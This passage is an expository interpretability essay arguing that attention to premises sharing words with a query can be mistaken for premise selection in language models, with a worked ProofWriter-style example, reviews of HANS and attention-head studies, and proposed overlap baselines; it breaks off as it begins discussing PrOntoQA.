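# Shared words between question and premises as a false sign of premise selection in language models

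## What it means to say that a model selects premises

Language models can answer questions whose answers follow from facts and rules in the prompt. Premise selection is the step of picking out the statements in the prompt that a proof of the answer needs, because of their role in that proof. Researchers look for this step inside the network, in the places from which the model copies information while it processes the question and in the vectors it computes. But the statements a proof needs often repeat words from the question, so a component that only finds repeated words will find many of these statements, and researchers can mistake the result for a recovered proof.

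### The task and a running example

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, gave the task a form that interpretability researchers have since borrowed. Each example contains English sentences that state facts ("Charlie is blue") or rules ("If someone is blue then they are kind"). These are the premises. A further statement, the query, is true or false depending on what follows from them. A program writes the sentences from templates over a small formal theory, so it can also compute the answer and its proofs. The following example copies that style:

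- P1: Erin is cold.
- P2: If someone is cold then they are rough.
- P3: If someone is rough then they are white.
- D1: Dave is kind.
- D2: Dave is young.
- D3: If someone is kind then they are green.
- D4: Erin is young.
- D5: If someone is young then they are smart.

The query is "Erin is white". P1 and P2 together yield "Erin is rough", which the prompt does not state, and this conclusion and P3 together yield the query. A proof tree records which premises yield which conclusions, up to the query. P1, P2 and P3 are the gold premises, meaning that the dataset's annotated proof uses them. D1 to D5 are distractors.

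The distractors are irrelevant only to this query. D1 and D3 prove "Dave is green", and D4 and D5 prove "Erin is smart". One version of Tafjord and colleagues' system derives every conclusion it can, one rule at a time, and then checks whether the query is among them. Such a system uses the distractors and still reasons correctly, so attention to D4 doesn't prove that a model reasons badly.

The gold label has limits too. Some queries in the dataset have more than 3,000 possible proofs, and a premise that isn't in the annotated proof may be useful in another. (The running example has only one proof.) A query like "Erin is green" has no proof, and counts as false or unknown depending on the convention. When the query is itself one of the premises, the proof is just that sentence, so the task requires only finding the repeated words.

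We need to look inside a model even when it answers correctly, because a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct proof. Tafjord and colleagues compared their system, ProofWriter, with an earlier one, PRover, on queries that need five steps of inference. Both systems answered 99.3% of the queries correctly, but their proofs matched an annotated proof in only 86.4% of cases for ProofWriter and 65.1% for PRover. The gap is large, even allowing for the strict scoring, which counted a whole proof as wrong if one node was wrong.

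### Where a head reads and what it writes

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers pass information to one another.

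Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. For a receiving token i, a head computes a score for each token j up to and including i. The score is the dot product q(i) · k(j), where q(i) is a linear function of the hidden state at i and k(j) is a linear function of the hidden state at j. (The literature calls q(i) a "query" too, but it is unrelated to the statement about Erin.) A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then applies another linear function to the hidden state at each j, takes the weighted sum of the results, applies one more linear map, and adds the output to the hidden state at i.

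Where a head reads is therefore separable from what it copies, as Elhage and colleagues stress. A head that attends to P1 may copy "cold", the information that the sentence is about Erin, or nothing useful for the proof. Because the weights add up to 1, a high weight on P1 means only that P1 scored higher than the alternatives in this prompt.

The weights also don't show why P1 scored high. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) study a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An earlier analysis had traced this to attention on the first "Sally", but they don't consider that a useful explanation, because the interesting part is why the heads attended there and not elsewhere. So they split the attention scores into contributions from interpretable features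 at the two tokens. They found that the heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from "Sally", the model produced generic aunt names instead.

In another of their cases, a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the correct option because of a feature that marks correct answers. Attention can thus depend on the role a piece of text plays as well as on the kind of word it is, and a plot of the attention weights would look much the same in either case.

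### Decoding information and showing that the model uses it

Attention weights and hidden states are long lists of numbers, so researchers often interpret them by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from those numbers. In the running example, a probe might take the attention each premise receives, or the hidden state at the premise's last token, and predict whether the premise is gold. If the probe does well on new prompts, the numbers contain information about which premises are gold.

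Decoding information from a model does not show how the information got there or whether the model relies on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising word identities. Control tasks, which give random labels to word types, measure how well a probe can score by memorisation alone. To test whether the model relies on the information, a researcher has to erase it or block the attention, then see whether the answers get worse.

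Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested both what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses, in a setting where the correct procedure is known. They trained small transformers on balanced brackets, such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network must identify the most recent bracket still open. Probes could decode nesting depth and the distance between two brackets in the parse tree from the hidden states, but erasing the directions that carried these quantities had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a randomly chosen link.

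Further interventions suggested that nesting depth and distance both feed into the computation of where to attend, so it would be too strong to call them unused. The networks also had only two layers with one head each, and the task was essentially to retrieve a single token. But the same kind of gap appears with a probe that reads truthfulness from a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features closest to the probe's direction were poor guides to behaviour. Features selected with the help of their activation statistics flipped the model's answers nearly three times as often.

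A successful intervention can show that a model uses a premise without showing how the model selected it. Suppose that blocking attention to P1 makes the model fail on "Erin is white". The answer then depends on P1, but the model would also fail if the attention head had found P1 by matching the word "Erin".

### Three claims

"The model selects the premises it needs" can mean any of the following.

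1. The model attends to the gold premises. While it processes the query, P1, P2 and P3 receive more attention than D1 to D5.
2. It attends to them because of their logical role. P1 receives attention because it satisfies the condition of a rule that leads towards the query, and would lose that attention if its role changed while its words stayed.
3. It combines them in the order of the proof. The model forms "Erin is rough" from P1 and P2, and applies P3 to the result.

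Only the second claim is about premise selection in the strict sense, and the third is about the proof tree. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) read reasoning trees from attention and score the detection of useful statements separately from their place in the tree. The third claim leaves the direction of search open. The tree fixes which step depends on which, but a model could also search backwards, from "white" to "rough" to "cold".

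Shared words are enough to make only the first claim true. Suppose a head only attends to earlier occurrences of the query's content words, "Erin" and "white". This is string matching, which means locating a sentence only because it repeats given words. The head attends to P1 and D4 because they contain "Erin", and to P3 because it contains "white". It misses P2, but the gold premises still receive more attention on average than the distractors, so a researcher who compares averages would find the first claim confirmed.

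The second claim is false of this head. It attends to D4 as much as to P1, though only P1 helps prove the query. If P3 is reversed to read "If someone is white then they are rough", the premises no longer prove the query, but the head attends to the altered rule exactly as before because it still contains "white".

The third claim also fails, because the head reads P1 and P3 in one step and never forms "Erin is rough". Attention to P2 would be more interesting evidence, since P2 shares no content word with the query, although it shares "cold" with P1 and "rough" with P3.

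### Origins in natural language inference

The same worry arose earlier about models' answers in natural language inference, where a model sees two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. That field calls the first sentence the premise and the second the hypothesis, so "premise" has a narrower sense there. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. Training on MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection, would have reinforced this rule, since they counted 2,158 examples that fit it and 261 that broke it.

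The HANS test covers three versions of the shortcut. The lexical overlap version assumes that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". The subsequence version assumes that a sentence entails any unbroken string of words within it, but "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced". The constituent version assumes that a sentence entails any complete phrase in its parse tree, but "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept". For each version, HANS has five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 sentence pairs generated from each template.

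BERT, then a leading model, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it got at least 95% right where the shortcut worked. Where the shortcut failed, it got 16% on lexical overlap, 4% on subsequences and 16% on constituents, although guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, with their errors spread evenly over both answers, and three linguists averaged 97%. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, its score rose to nearly 100%, which indicates that the original training data caused much of the failure. The gains carried over unevenly to sentence types held out of the extra training, and BERT still scored zero on some of them.

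BERT-type models still fail when researchers train them the old way. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), such models scored 52% overall and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the examples. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a score of 9.5% on the lexical-overlap cases where the shortcut misleads. Larger models do better, with some odd exceptions. GPT-4o scored 82% overall in Min and colleagues' tests. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, without examples in the prompt, got every misleading lexical-overlap case right, but only 73.5% of the subsequence cases and 80% of the constituent cases. LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 40.7% on lexical overlap without examples, but only 3.6% when shown three worked examples.

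In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that examples had the opposite effect. Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS with no examples and much better with even one. The choice of examples may explain part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from MNLI, where the shortcut usually works, while Madaan and colleagues seem to have taken theirs from each benchmark being tested. The two groups also tested different models.

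These models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones presumably score higher. But HANS grades answers, and a model can answer well while some of its parts still track shared words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, examined hidden states in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that reused most of its words but had a different meaning. They found errors throughout the models' layers in which shared words outweighed meaning. These errors were rarer in later layers but did not disappear, even with instruction tuning. Attention heads compute their scores from hidden states like these, and many probes take them as input, so both can easily pick up word overlap.

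## How attention heads find premises by matching words

A head's scoring rule is enough to make it attend to P1, P3 and D4 because they repeat "Erin" or "white". How much attention each gets depends on how many other premises repeat the same words.

### Why identical tokens score high

The score q(i) · k(j) can be rewritten as x(i)ᵀ A x(j). Here x(i) and x(j) are the hidden states at the receiving token and the earlier one, and the matrix A combines the two linear functions that produce q(i) and k(j). Training fixes A, and A then determines which pairs of hidden states score high. (Real models also rescale the score and take account of position, which doesn't matter yet.)

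If A is the identity matrix, the score is x(i) · x(j), which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Two occurrences of "white" start out with the same word vector, while the vectors of unrelated words tend to be nearly perpendicular because the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If every word vector had a squared length of 3 and different words were exactly perpendicular, a repeated word would score 3 and any other word 0. A real head's matrix is never the identity, because a head compares vectors only within a small subspace. But a head can still match words if A acts roughly like the identity on the directions that distinguish words.

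Elhage and colleagues checked this from the weights of a two-layer model by looking at the eigenvalues of such matrices. A positive eigenvalue marks a direction that raises the score when it is present at both tokens, and the heads that matched repeated tokens had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, ran a similar test on MonoBERT, a model that ranks passages for a search engine. They treated each hidden state as the sum of a part common to all tokens of the search text (or of the passage), a part for the word's own content, and a remainder. If the cross terms are negligible, the score splits into two terms. One is the same for every pair of tokens and directs attention from the search text to the passage in general, and the other is higher when the words' content is similar.

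To measure the second term, they decomposed A into singular vectors and summed the dot products of each left vector with its matching right vector, weighted by the singular values. This sum is the trace of A, which is also the sum of its eigenvalues, so the two tests are closely related. Heads they had already flagged based on attention patterns tended to score high on both terms.

### A softmax over eight premises

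A simplified head might give each of the running example's eight premises a score of 3 if it contains a matching word and 0 otherwise. A real head scores tokens, so a researcher would add up the weights within each sentence. The softmax turns a score s into a weight proportional to eˢ, so a premise with a matching word gets e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of one without.

| Matching premises | Attention on each match | On all matches together | On each other premise |
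|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 44% | 87% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 31% | 92% | 1.5% |

At the word "white" in the query "Erin is white", only P3 matches, and it gets 20.1 / (20.1 + 7) = 74% of the attention. At "Erin", P1 and D4 match and get 44% each. By the end of the query, earlier layers may have combined both words in one hidden state. A head that reads from that state matches P1, P3 and D4, and each gets 31%.

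In this last case, the average gold premise receives 21% of the head's attention and the average distractor 7%. The ratio is nearly three to one, even though P2 receives no more attention than an irrelevant rule about Dave.

Changing D4 to "Fiona is young" leaves the proof of the query the same but raises attention on P1 and P3 from 31% to 44%. Distractors that share words with the query reduce attention on the gold premises even if the model does no reasoning. Attention on the gold premises can therefore fall when a study makes the distractors "harder", even if the model never considered the distractors. Longer prompts also reduce attention on a matching premise. A single match gets 74% among eight premises, 57% among 16 and 39% among 32.

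The toy head has to put all its attention on premises, but real heads don't. According to Elhage and colleagues, heads of this kind attend to the first token of the text when nothing matches, and copy almost nothing from it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found that such resting tokens took 60% of the raw attention. If the toy prompt began with a resting token that scored 4, attention on a single match would fall from 74% to 25%. Researchers often rescale the weights on the premises to add up to 1, which restores the 74%. But rescaling can also make a head appear to strongly favor one premise when it put almost no attention on any of them.

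### Same-token heads and induction heads

Two types of attention head match repeated tokens. A same-token head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token, while an induction head attends to the token that followed that occurrence. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) scores both types on the same input, which consists of a random string of 500 tokens, a separator, and the same string again. For each token in the second copy, one score measures attention to the identical token in the first copy, and the other measures attention to the token after it. Random strings have no grammar or meaning, so a head that scores high on them must be able to use repetition to find the tokens it attends to.

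*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) reports same-token heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The model was given sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". At the second "John", the same-token heads attend to the first "John" and write out a signal that the name has occurred before. Later heads use this signal to shift the answer-producing heads' attention away from "John", so those heads copy "Mary". A strong match therefore doesn't show whether later layers use the matched text to produce an answer or to rule one out.

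The same circuit contains induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines by two properties. On repeated random text, an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output makes that token more likely to come next. After "A B … A", for example, it makes "B" more likely. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies each token's identity into the hidden state of the next token. The induction head builds its keys from this copied information, so its query for "A" best matches the token right after the earlier "A", which is "B".

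In the running example, an induction head at "Erin" in the query attends to the word "is" in P1 and D4. The attention pattern is more misleading one token later.

### Longer repeats draw more attention

At "is" in the query, matching a single token does not distinguish between the premises, because all eight contain "is". Many heads respond to the longer repeat "Erin is", which appears only in P1 and D4.

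Oskin measured this on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each. For every pair of tokens, he counted how many consecutive tokens matched and compared the attention with the head's average at the same distance. Across all heads, tokens that followed a one-token match received 1.71 times the average attention, those that followed a two-token match received 3.80 times, and those that followed a match of three or more tokens received 4.6 times. Same-token alignment gave similar numbers: 1.72, 3.80 and 5.6.

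Individual heads were far more extreme. One induction-type head in layer 18 went from 20.7 times the average to 176.3 times, and a same-token head in layer 15 went from 16.3 to 100. Of the 107 heads that at least tripled their attention after a single-token match, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches. The toy head's factor of 20 is therefore realistic for the strongest matching heads but much too high for a typical one.

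As a rough illustration, these ratios can be treated as relative weights for the eight tokens that follow "is" in the premises. With the average figures, "cold" in P1 and "young" in D4 get 21% each, and the other six get about 10% each. With the figures for the layer-18 head, "cold" and "young" get 37% each, and the other six get 4% each. The head attends as strongly to "young", which does not help prove "white", as it does to "cold". A researcher who sees it attend from "Erin is" to "cold" might well mistake this for the first step of the proof, because the proof starts from "Erin is cold". Datasets written from templates contain many such repeated word sequences.

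Matching heads can do more than count repeated tokens. Oskin identified 16 heads that read from distant earlier occurrences of the current word, and compared the occurrences they read from with those given by a simple rule, which selects the occurrence with the longest matching run of words before it. The two agreed only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads led to the model's own next word and the rule didn't. In nearly four-fifths of those cases, the heads' occurrence shared no preceding word with the current text, but it often came from the same scene or concerned the same person. Little overlap is expected where the heads and the rule disagree, and Oskin did not disable any heads to test their role. The comparison also covered only earlier occurrences of the same word. It suggests that the repeated word provides the candidates and that context can help to select among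 them.

### Retrieving what belongs to an entity

If a model has found "Erin" in P1, it still has to get from "Erin" to "cold". Researchers call the link between the two items binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies binding with lists like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by "What does Tim love?" It distinguishes three mechanisms by what information the model carries to the end of the question.

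- Positional: the model carries the place of Tim's clause in the list (fourth) and fetches the answer from there.
- Lexical: it carries "Tim" and fetches whatever is bound to that name.
- Reflexive: it carries a pointer to "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already obtained.

The reflexive mechanism is indirect because these models can only attend backwards. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in its clause, so the hidden state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. An earlier step therefore has to produce a pointer to "Tim".

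To tell the mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They then copied the hidden state at the second prompt's last token into the run on the first prompt. If that state carries a position (second), the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", "pie". If the copied state has no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

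When the list had 20 clauses, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last clauses. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring clauses. There the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. The lexical one dominated when the answer came at the end of its clause, and the reflexive one when it came at the beginning. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone reached 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading the probability evenly. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The lexical mechanism weakened when long stretches of filler text separated the clauses.

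To test whether the "pointer" was simply the answer, already retrieved, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, a word absent from the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the hidden state from the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. The earlier state must therefore have held a pointer, which the model could not use because its target was absent. The later layer's result also rules out the possibility that the model suppresses any word missing from its prompt.

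Facts such as "Erin is cold" are bindings too, so these results are relevant to premise selection. Position can carry part of the signal, especially for premises at the start or end of the list. If a dataset tends to put gold premises there, a head or probe can benefit without using the logic, and shuffling the premises is an easy precaution. In these experiments every entity also occurred in only one clause, so clauses about the same entity never competed. Erin occurs in both P1 and D4, and none of the three mechanisms explains why a model would choose "cold" over "young", as premise selection requires.

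### Exact words first, meaning later

Search engines also have to pick out the passages that bear on a question. Many use a cross-encoder, a transformer that reads the search text and a passage together and outputs a relevance score. Vast and colleagues (2025) studied one, MonoBERT, and found heads that attend strongly between the two texts when the passage is relevant. In early to middle layers these heads matched the same term in both texts, and from the middle layers on they matched tokens by their meaning in context.

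*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026), a longer study by the same group, found the same two stages in three models, including on subjects outside their training data. These heads were also among the components that contributed most to the relevance score. In one test, the researchers blocked the tokens of a passage from attending to one another, so that no word could take information directly from the others. Doing this in the early layers did little harm to the ranking, and the models still ranked passages far better than chance when it was done in every layer. A good part of the matching therefore seems to work on isolated words, although some context may still have reached the passage through the search text.

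The division between early and late layers isn't clean. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) found 13 matching heads spread over the first nine of the 12 layers in a smaller cross-encoder. These heads attended strongly to repeated words and mildly to similar ones, such as "Toronto" for "Quebec". When Lu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages, the relevance score fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for passages with an added repeat of a search word, and from −2.0 to −4.6 for passages with an added similar word.

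They also found that the first occurrence of a search word raised attention sharply and that further occurrences added little. The toy softmax behaves similarly: total attention on the matches is 74% with one match, 87% with two and 92% with three. The model also gave more weight to rare words, using information about word frequency stored in its word vectors. If language models do something similar, a shared name like "Erin" would count for more than a shared "is".

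Cross-encoders of this type attend in both directions and are trained to find relevant text, so the layer numbers won't carry over to a model that writes answers. In both kinds of model, though, a head's depth is probably poor evidence of what it matches. Some circuit studies describe heads that locate the rule with the queried conclusion. These heads could be matching the word "white" in an early layer or something closer to its meaning in a late one.

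### Copying words and copying meanings

Models that write text also have separate heads for words and for meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy text one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

They identified token heads and concept heads by intervention. Each prompt contained a string of random tokens, then a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), and then the random string again. In a second version, they replaced the first half with other tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then transferred the output of one head at a time from the original prompt to the altered one, just before the word should begin. If a head raised the probability of "ax", the word's second token, it was presumably carrying the whole word. To find token heads,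 they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the first one instead of the second. Few heads ranked near the top on both measures. Token heads attended mostly to the next token to be copied, and concept heads mostly to the last token of the word, where models tend to store its meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group of heads in Llama 2 7B and gave the model lists of ten words to reproduce or transform. Without the concept heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense strings, but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. When they disabled 32 token heads and asked for a verbatim copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. In the same test, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

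A further experiment tested what the concept heads transmit. The researchers recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese, so the heads seem to carry meaning largely independent of language.

Disabling the token heads had less clear effects in Pythia 6.9B, and the two routes were harder to separate for single-token words. The limit on single-token words matters here because words like "cold" and "white" in logic datasets are mostly single tokens.

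Still, the dual-route account adds a third possibility between string matching and deduction, which is matching by meaning. If someone rewrites P3 as "If someone is rough then they are the colour of snow", a head that matches strings no longer finds it from the query "Erin is white", but a head that matches meanings may. So may the retrieval heads that other researchers have found to copy content without its exact wording. Oskin's long-context tests suggest that models can make such matches in prompts this short. Models answered at least 90% of questions that described an item without naming it when the item was about a thousand tokens back, but almost none when it was 32,000 tokens back.

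If the head found the reworded P3, that would show that it doesn't depend on the word "white". But it might find the rule just as easily with its two halves swapped, as a head that matches strings would, even though the swap would break the proof.

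## Measuring how well shared words alone find the premises

A short program that only compares words can show how many gold premises a head could find by matching words. The program selects the premises that share words with the query, and the researcher scores its selection the same way as a probe's. This score is the overlap baseline. If a probe does no better than the baseline, its score is not evidence of premise selection.

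### Counting shared words

The simplest measure is the overlap count, the number of distinct content words that appear in both the query and the premise. Jaccard overlap divides this count by the number of distinct content words in the two sentences together, so long premises don't score high just because they contain many words. In the running example, the query "Erin is white" has the content words "Erin" and "white", and P1 has "Erin" and "cold". They share one word out of three, so the count is 1 and the Jaccard overlap is 1/3. P3 and D4 get the same values, and the other five premises get 0 on both.

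TF-IDF also weights words by rarity. It multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a sentence by ln(N/n), where N is the number of premises and n is the number that contain the word. "White" occurs in one of the eight premises and weighs ln 8 ≈ 2.08, while "Erin" occurs in two and weighs ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Each sentence becomes a vector of these weights, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Compared with the question, P3 scores 0.69, D4 scores 0.45 and P1 scores 0.39. The distractor D4 scores higher than P1 because its other word, "young", is the most common content word in the prompt and weighs little, so "Erin" makes up most of its vector.

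BM25, a standard ranking formula for search engines, uses similar weights, but each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and it corrects for sentence length differently. It gives P1 and D4 the same score. These details change how premises are ranked, but they don't affect a program that selects every premise that shares any word with the question.

Three decisions about words affect all of these measures.

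- **Function words.** All eight premises contain "is", so a count that includes it would select everything. It makes sense to drop function words, along with template words like "someone" and "people". But many heads respond to longer repeats such as "Erin is", so a second version of the baseline should count shared pairs of neighbouring words. In the running example, that version selects P1 and D4.
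- **Word forms.** "Cat" and "cats" are usually different tokens to a model but the same word to a reader. A researcher can run the baseline once with exact forms and once with dictionary forms, and report both.
- **Negation.** "Erin is not white" has the same proof as "Erin is white", with the answer false instead of true. The two should get the same baseline, so "not" belongs with the function words.

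Negation also affects the gold premises. In the version of ProofWriter where anything unprovable counts as false, a proof can rely on the absence of a fact. Tafjord and colleagues record such an absence as a leaf of the proof tree, although no sentence in the prompt states it. No matcher or probe could select it, so it shouldn't count against their recall. Queries without a proof have no gold premises and have to be left out.

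### One round of matching, or two

Selecting every premise that shares a content word with the query gives P1, P3 and D4. Two of these three are gold, so precision is 2/3. The selection includes two of the three gold premises, so recall is also 2/3. F1, their harmonic mean, is therefore 2/3 as well.

A second round also uses the words of the premises already selected. "Cold" and "rough" bring in P2, and "young" brings in D2 and D5. The program has now selected all the gold premises, but half of its selections are distractors. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is again 2/3. A third round adds D1, which lowers F1 to 0.60, and a fourth adds D3, which lowers it to 0.55.

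P2 is the informative premise because matching the query's words can't explain attention to it, though something short of deduction still could. These rounds of matching treat a rule as a set of words and ignore which half is the condition. A slightly more sophisticated program could search for the shortest chain of shared words from "Erin" to "white". It would find Erin–cold–rough–white, select P1, P2 and P3, and score a perfect 1. It would select the same premises if P3 were reversed. In an example this simple, even perfect selection doesn't distinguish deduction from following a chain of words.

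### Adjusting a probe's score

The adjusted score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score a probe closes:

(F_probe − F_match) / (1 − F_match)

A perfect probe gets 1, a probe that only equals matching gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

Suppose a probe has an F1 of 0.80 on the running example. Three premises picked at random would score 0.375 on average, so the probe's adjusted score relative to random choice is (0.80 − 0.375) / 0.625 = 0.68. Relative to one round of matching, its adjusted score is only (0.80 − 0.667) / 0.333 = 0.40. Selecting all eight premises also ignores words but scores higher than random choice, with an F1 of 0.55, which would put the probe's adjusted score at 0.56.

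Hou and colleagues use a formula of this form for their attention probe, with a randomly initialised model as the baseline. Their F1 is a macro average, the mean of the F1 for gold premises and the F1 for distractors. By that measure, one round of matching scores 0.73 on the running example instead of 0.67. The probe and the baseline therefore need the same version of F1.

The adjusted score doesn't show which premises the probe found. A probe that selects only P1 and P3 has an F1 of 0.80, and so does one that selects only P1 and P2. The first improves on matching by leaving out D4, but only the second finds the informative premise, P2. Recall on gold premises that share no word with the query distinguishes the two probes and is worth reporting next to the adjusted score.

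The comparison is also slightly unfair because the probe learns from labelled examples and the matching program above does not. The probe may learn, for example, how much a shared name should count compared with a shared attribute. A fairer baseline is a small classifier trained on the same examples, with only the overlap measures as input. Adding each premise's position, and whether it is a fact or a rule, would show how much those cues help.

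When word matching is nearly perfect, the adjusted score becomes unstable. With a baseline of 0.95, a change of 0.01 in the probe's F1 changes the adjusted score by 0.2. On such data I would distrust the adjusted score and look for a harder test set.

### Comparing premises with equal overlap

Another approach is to compare each premise only with others that share the same number of words with the query. In the running example, P1, P3 and D4 each share one word with the query, and P2, D1, D2, D3 and D5 share none. A good probe should score P1 and P3 above D4, and P2 above the other four distractors.

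A convenient measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen gold premise scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor, with ties counting as half. The overlap count gives all the premises within a group the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 in both groups. Across all eight premises, its AUC is 0.73, entirely because gold premises share more words with the query on average.

Researchers can use the same idea to choose test items. An overlap-matched subset contains only items whose gold premises and distractors overlap equally with the query. The running example would be excluded because its gold premises share an average of 0.67 words with the query, while its distractors share an average of 0.2.

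If too few items qualify, a researcher can leave the prompts whole and pair up individual premises for scoring. P1 pairs with D4 because both contain "Erin". P2 pairs with D5, which, like P2, shares no words with the query but shares one with a premise that does. No distractor contains "white", so P3 drops out unless someone writes one that does. Pairs should match in both the number and the kind of shared words, because an attention head may treat names and attributes differently.

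Matching by selection probably leaves items that are harder than average, because the remaining items tend to have several rules with the same conclusion or many facts about the person in the query. A low score on this subset may therefore partly reflect difficulty rather than reliance on shared words. Results for the full set, broken down by overlap, help to separate the two effects.

### Test sets written from templates

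How well word matching works depends heavily on how a dataset was built. ProofWriter builds on RuleTaker, a dataset generated from small logical theories and introduced in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020). For theories that use only attributes, the generator draws four names from a pool of 10 and seven attributes from a pool of 14, then combines them into as many as 16 facts and nine rules. Because each theory draws on so few words, distractors often repeat the words of the query.

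Gold premises are also rarer than in the running example. Clark and colleagues took 5,904 provable queries and deleted each sentence of the prompt in turn. Of the 113,978 deletions, 20,746 (18%) removed a sentence that every proof needs, so random choice would score about 0.18, compared with 0.375 in the running example.

The deletions also tested which sentences a trained model relied on. The sentences whose removal flipped its answer matched the necessary ones with an average F1 of 0.92. Adjusting for random choice lowers this to about 0.91, and adjusting for a matcher that scored 2/3 would lower it to 0.77. The adjustment therefore lowers a very high score much less than a middling one like 0.80.

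Proof depth matters even more. When the query is itself a premise (depth 0), matching finds the whole proof. At depth 1, in theories with only attributes and no negation, each gold fact contains the query's name and the gold rule contains the query's attribute, so one round of matching has perfect recall. Rules like P2 first appear at depth 2. In the RuleTaker test set with the deepest proofs, 53% of the 20,192 queries have depth 0 or 1, so an average over all queries is a poor measure of how well a model finds premises that matching can't find.

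A real item with a deep proof looks very different from the running example. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a ProofWriter prompt with 23 premises and the query "Fiona is nice". The proof uses six gold premises, in this order: Fiona is cold, cold people are green, green people are young, people who are green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are green and red are nice.

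One round of word matching selects two facts about Fiona and three rules that contain "nice". Only two of the five are gold, and F1 is 0.36. The second round selects 22 of the 23 premises and scores 0.43, hardly better than the 0.41 for selecting everything. Searching for the shortest chain of words doesn't help much either. Seven equally short chains lead from "Fiona" to "nice", and the only one made up entirely of gold premises misses three of the six.

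ProofWriter lists all the proofs of each provable query, so a researcher can score the probe and the matcher each against the proof that best fits its selection. The queries aren't independent, because many share a theory. One version of the deepest dataset has 100,030 queries but only 4,935 theories, or about 20 queries per theory, so error bars should be calculated with the theory as the unit.

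### Invented words

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, modeled PrOntoQA on ProofWriter. Each PrOntoQA item describes a small hierarchy of concepts and has exactly one proof. Some items use invented concepts, such as "yumpus", so that a language model can't answer from what it learned in pretraining.

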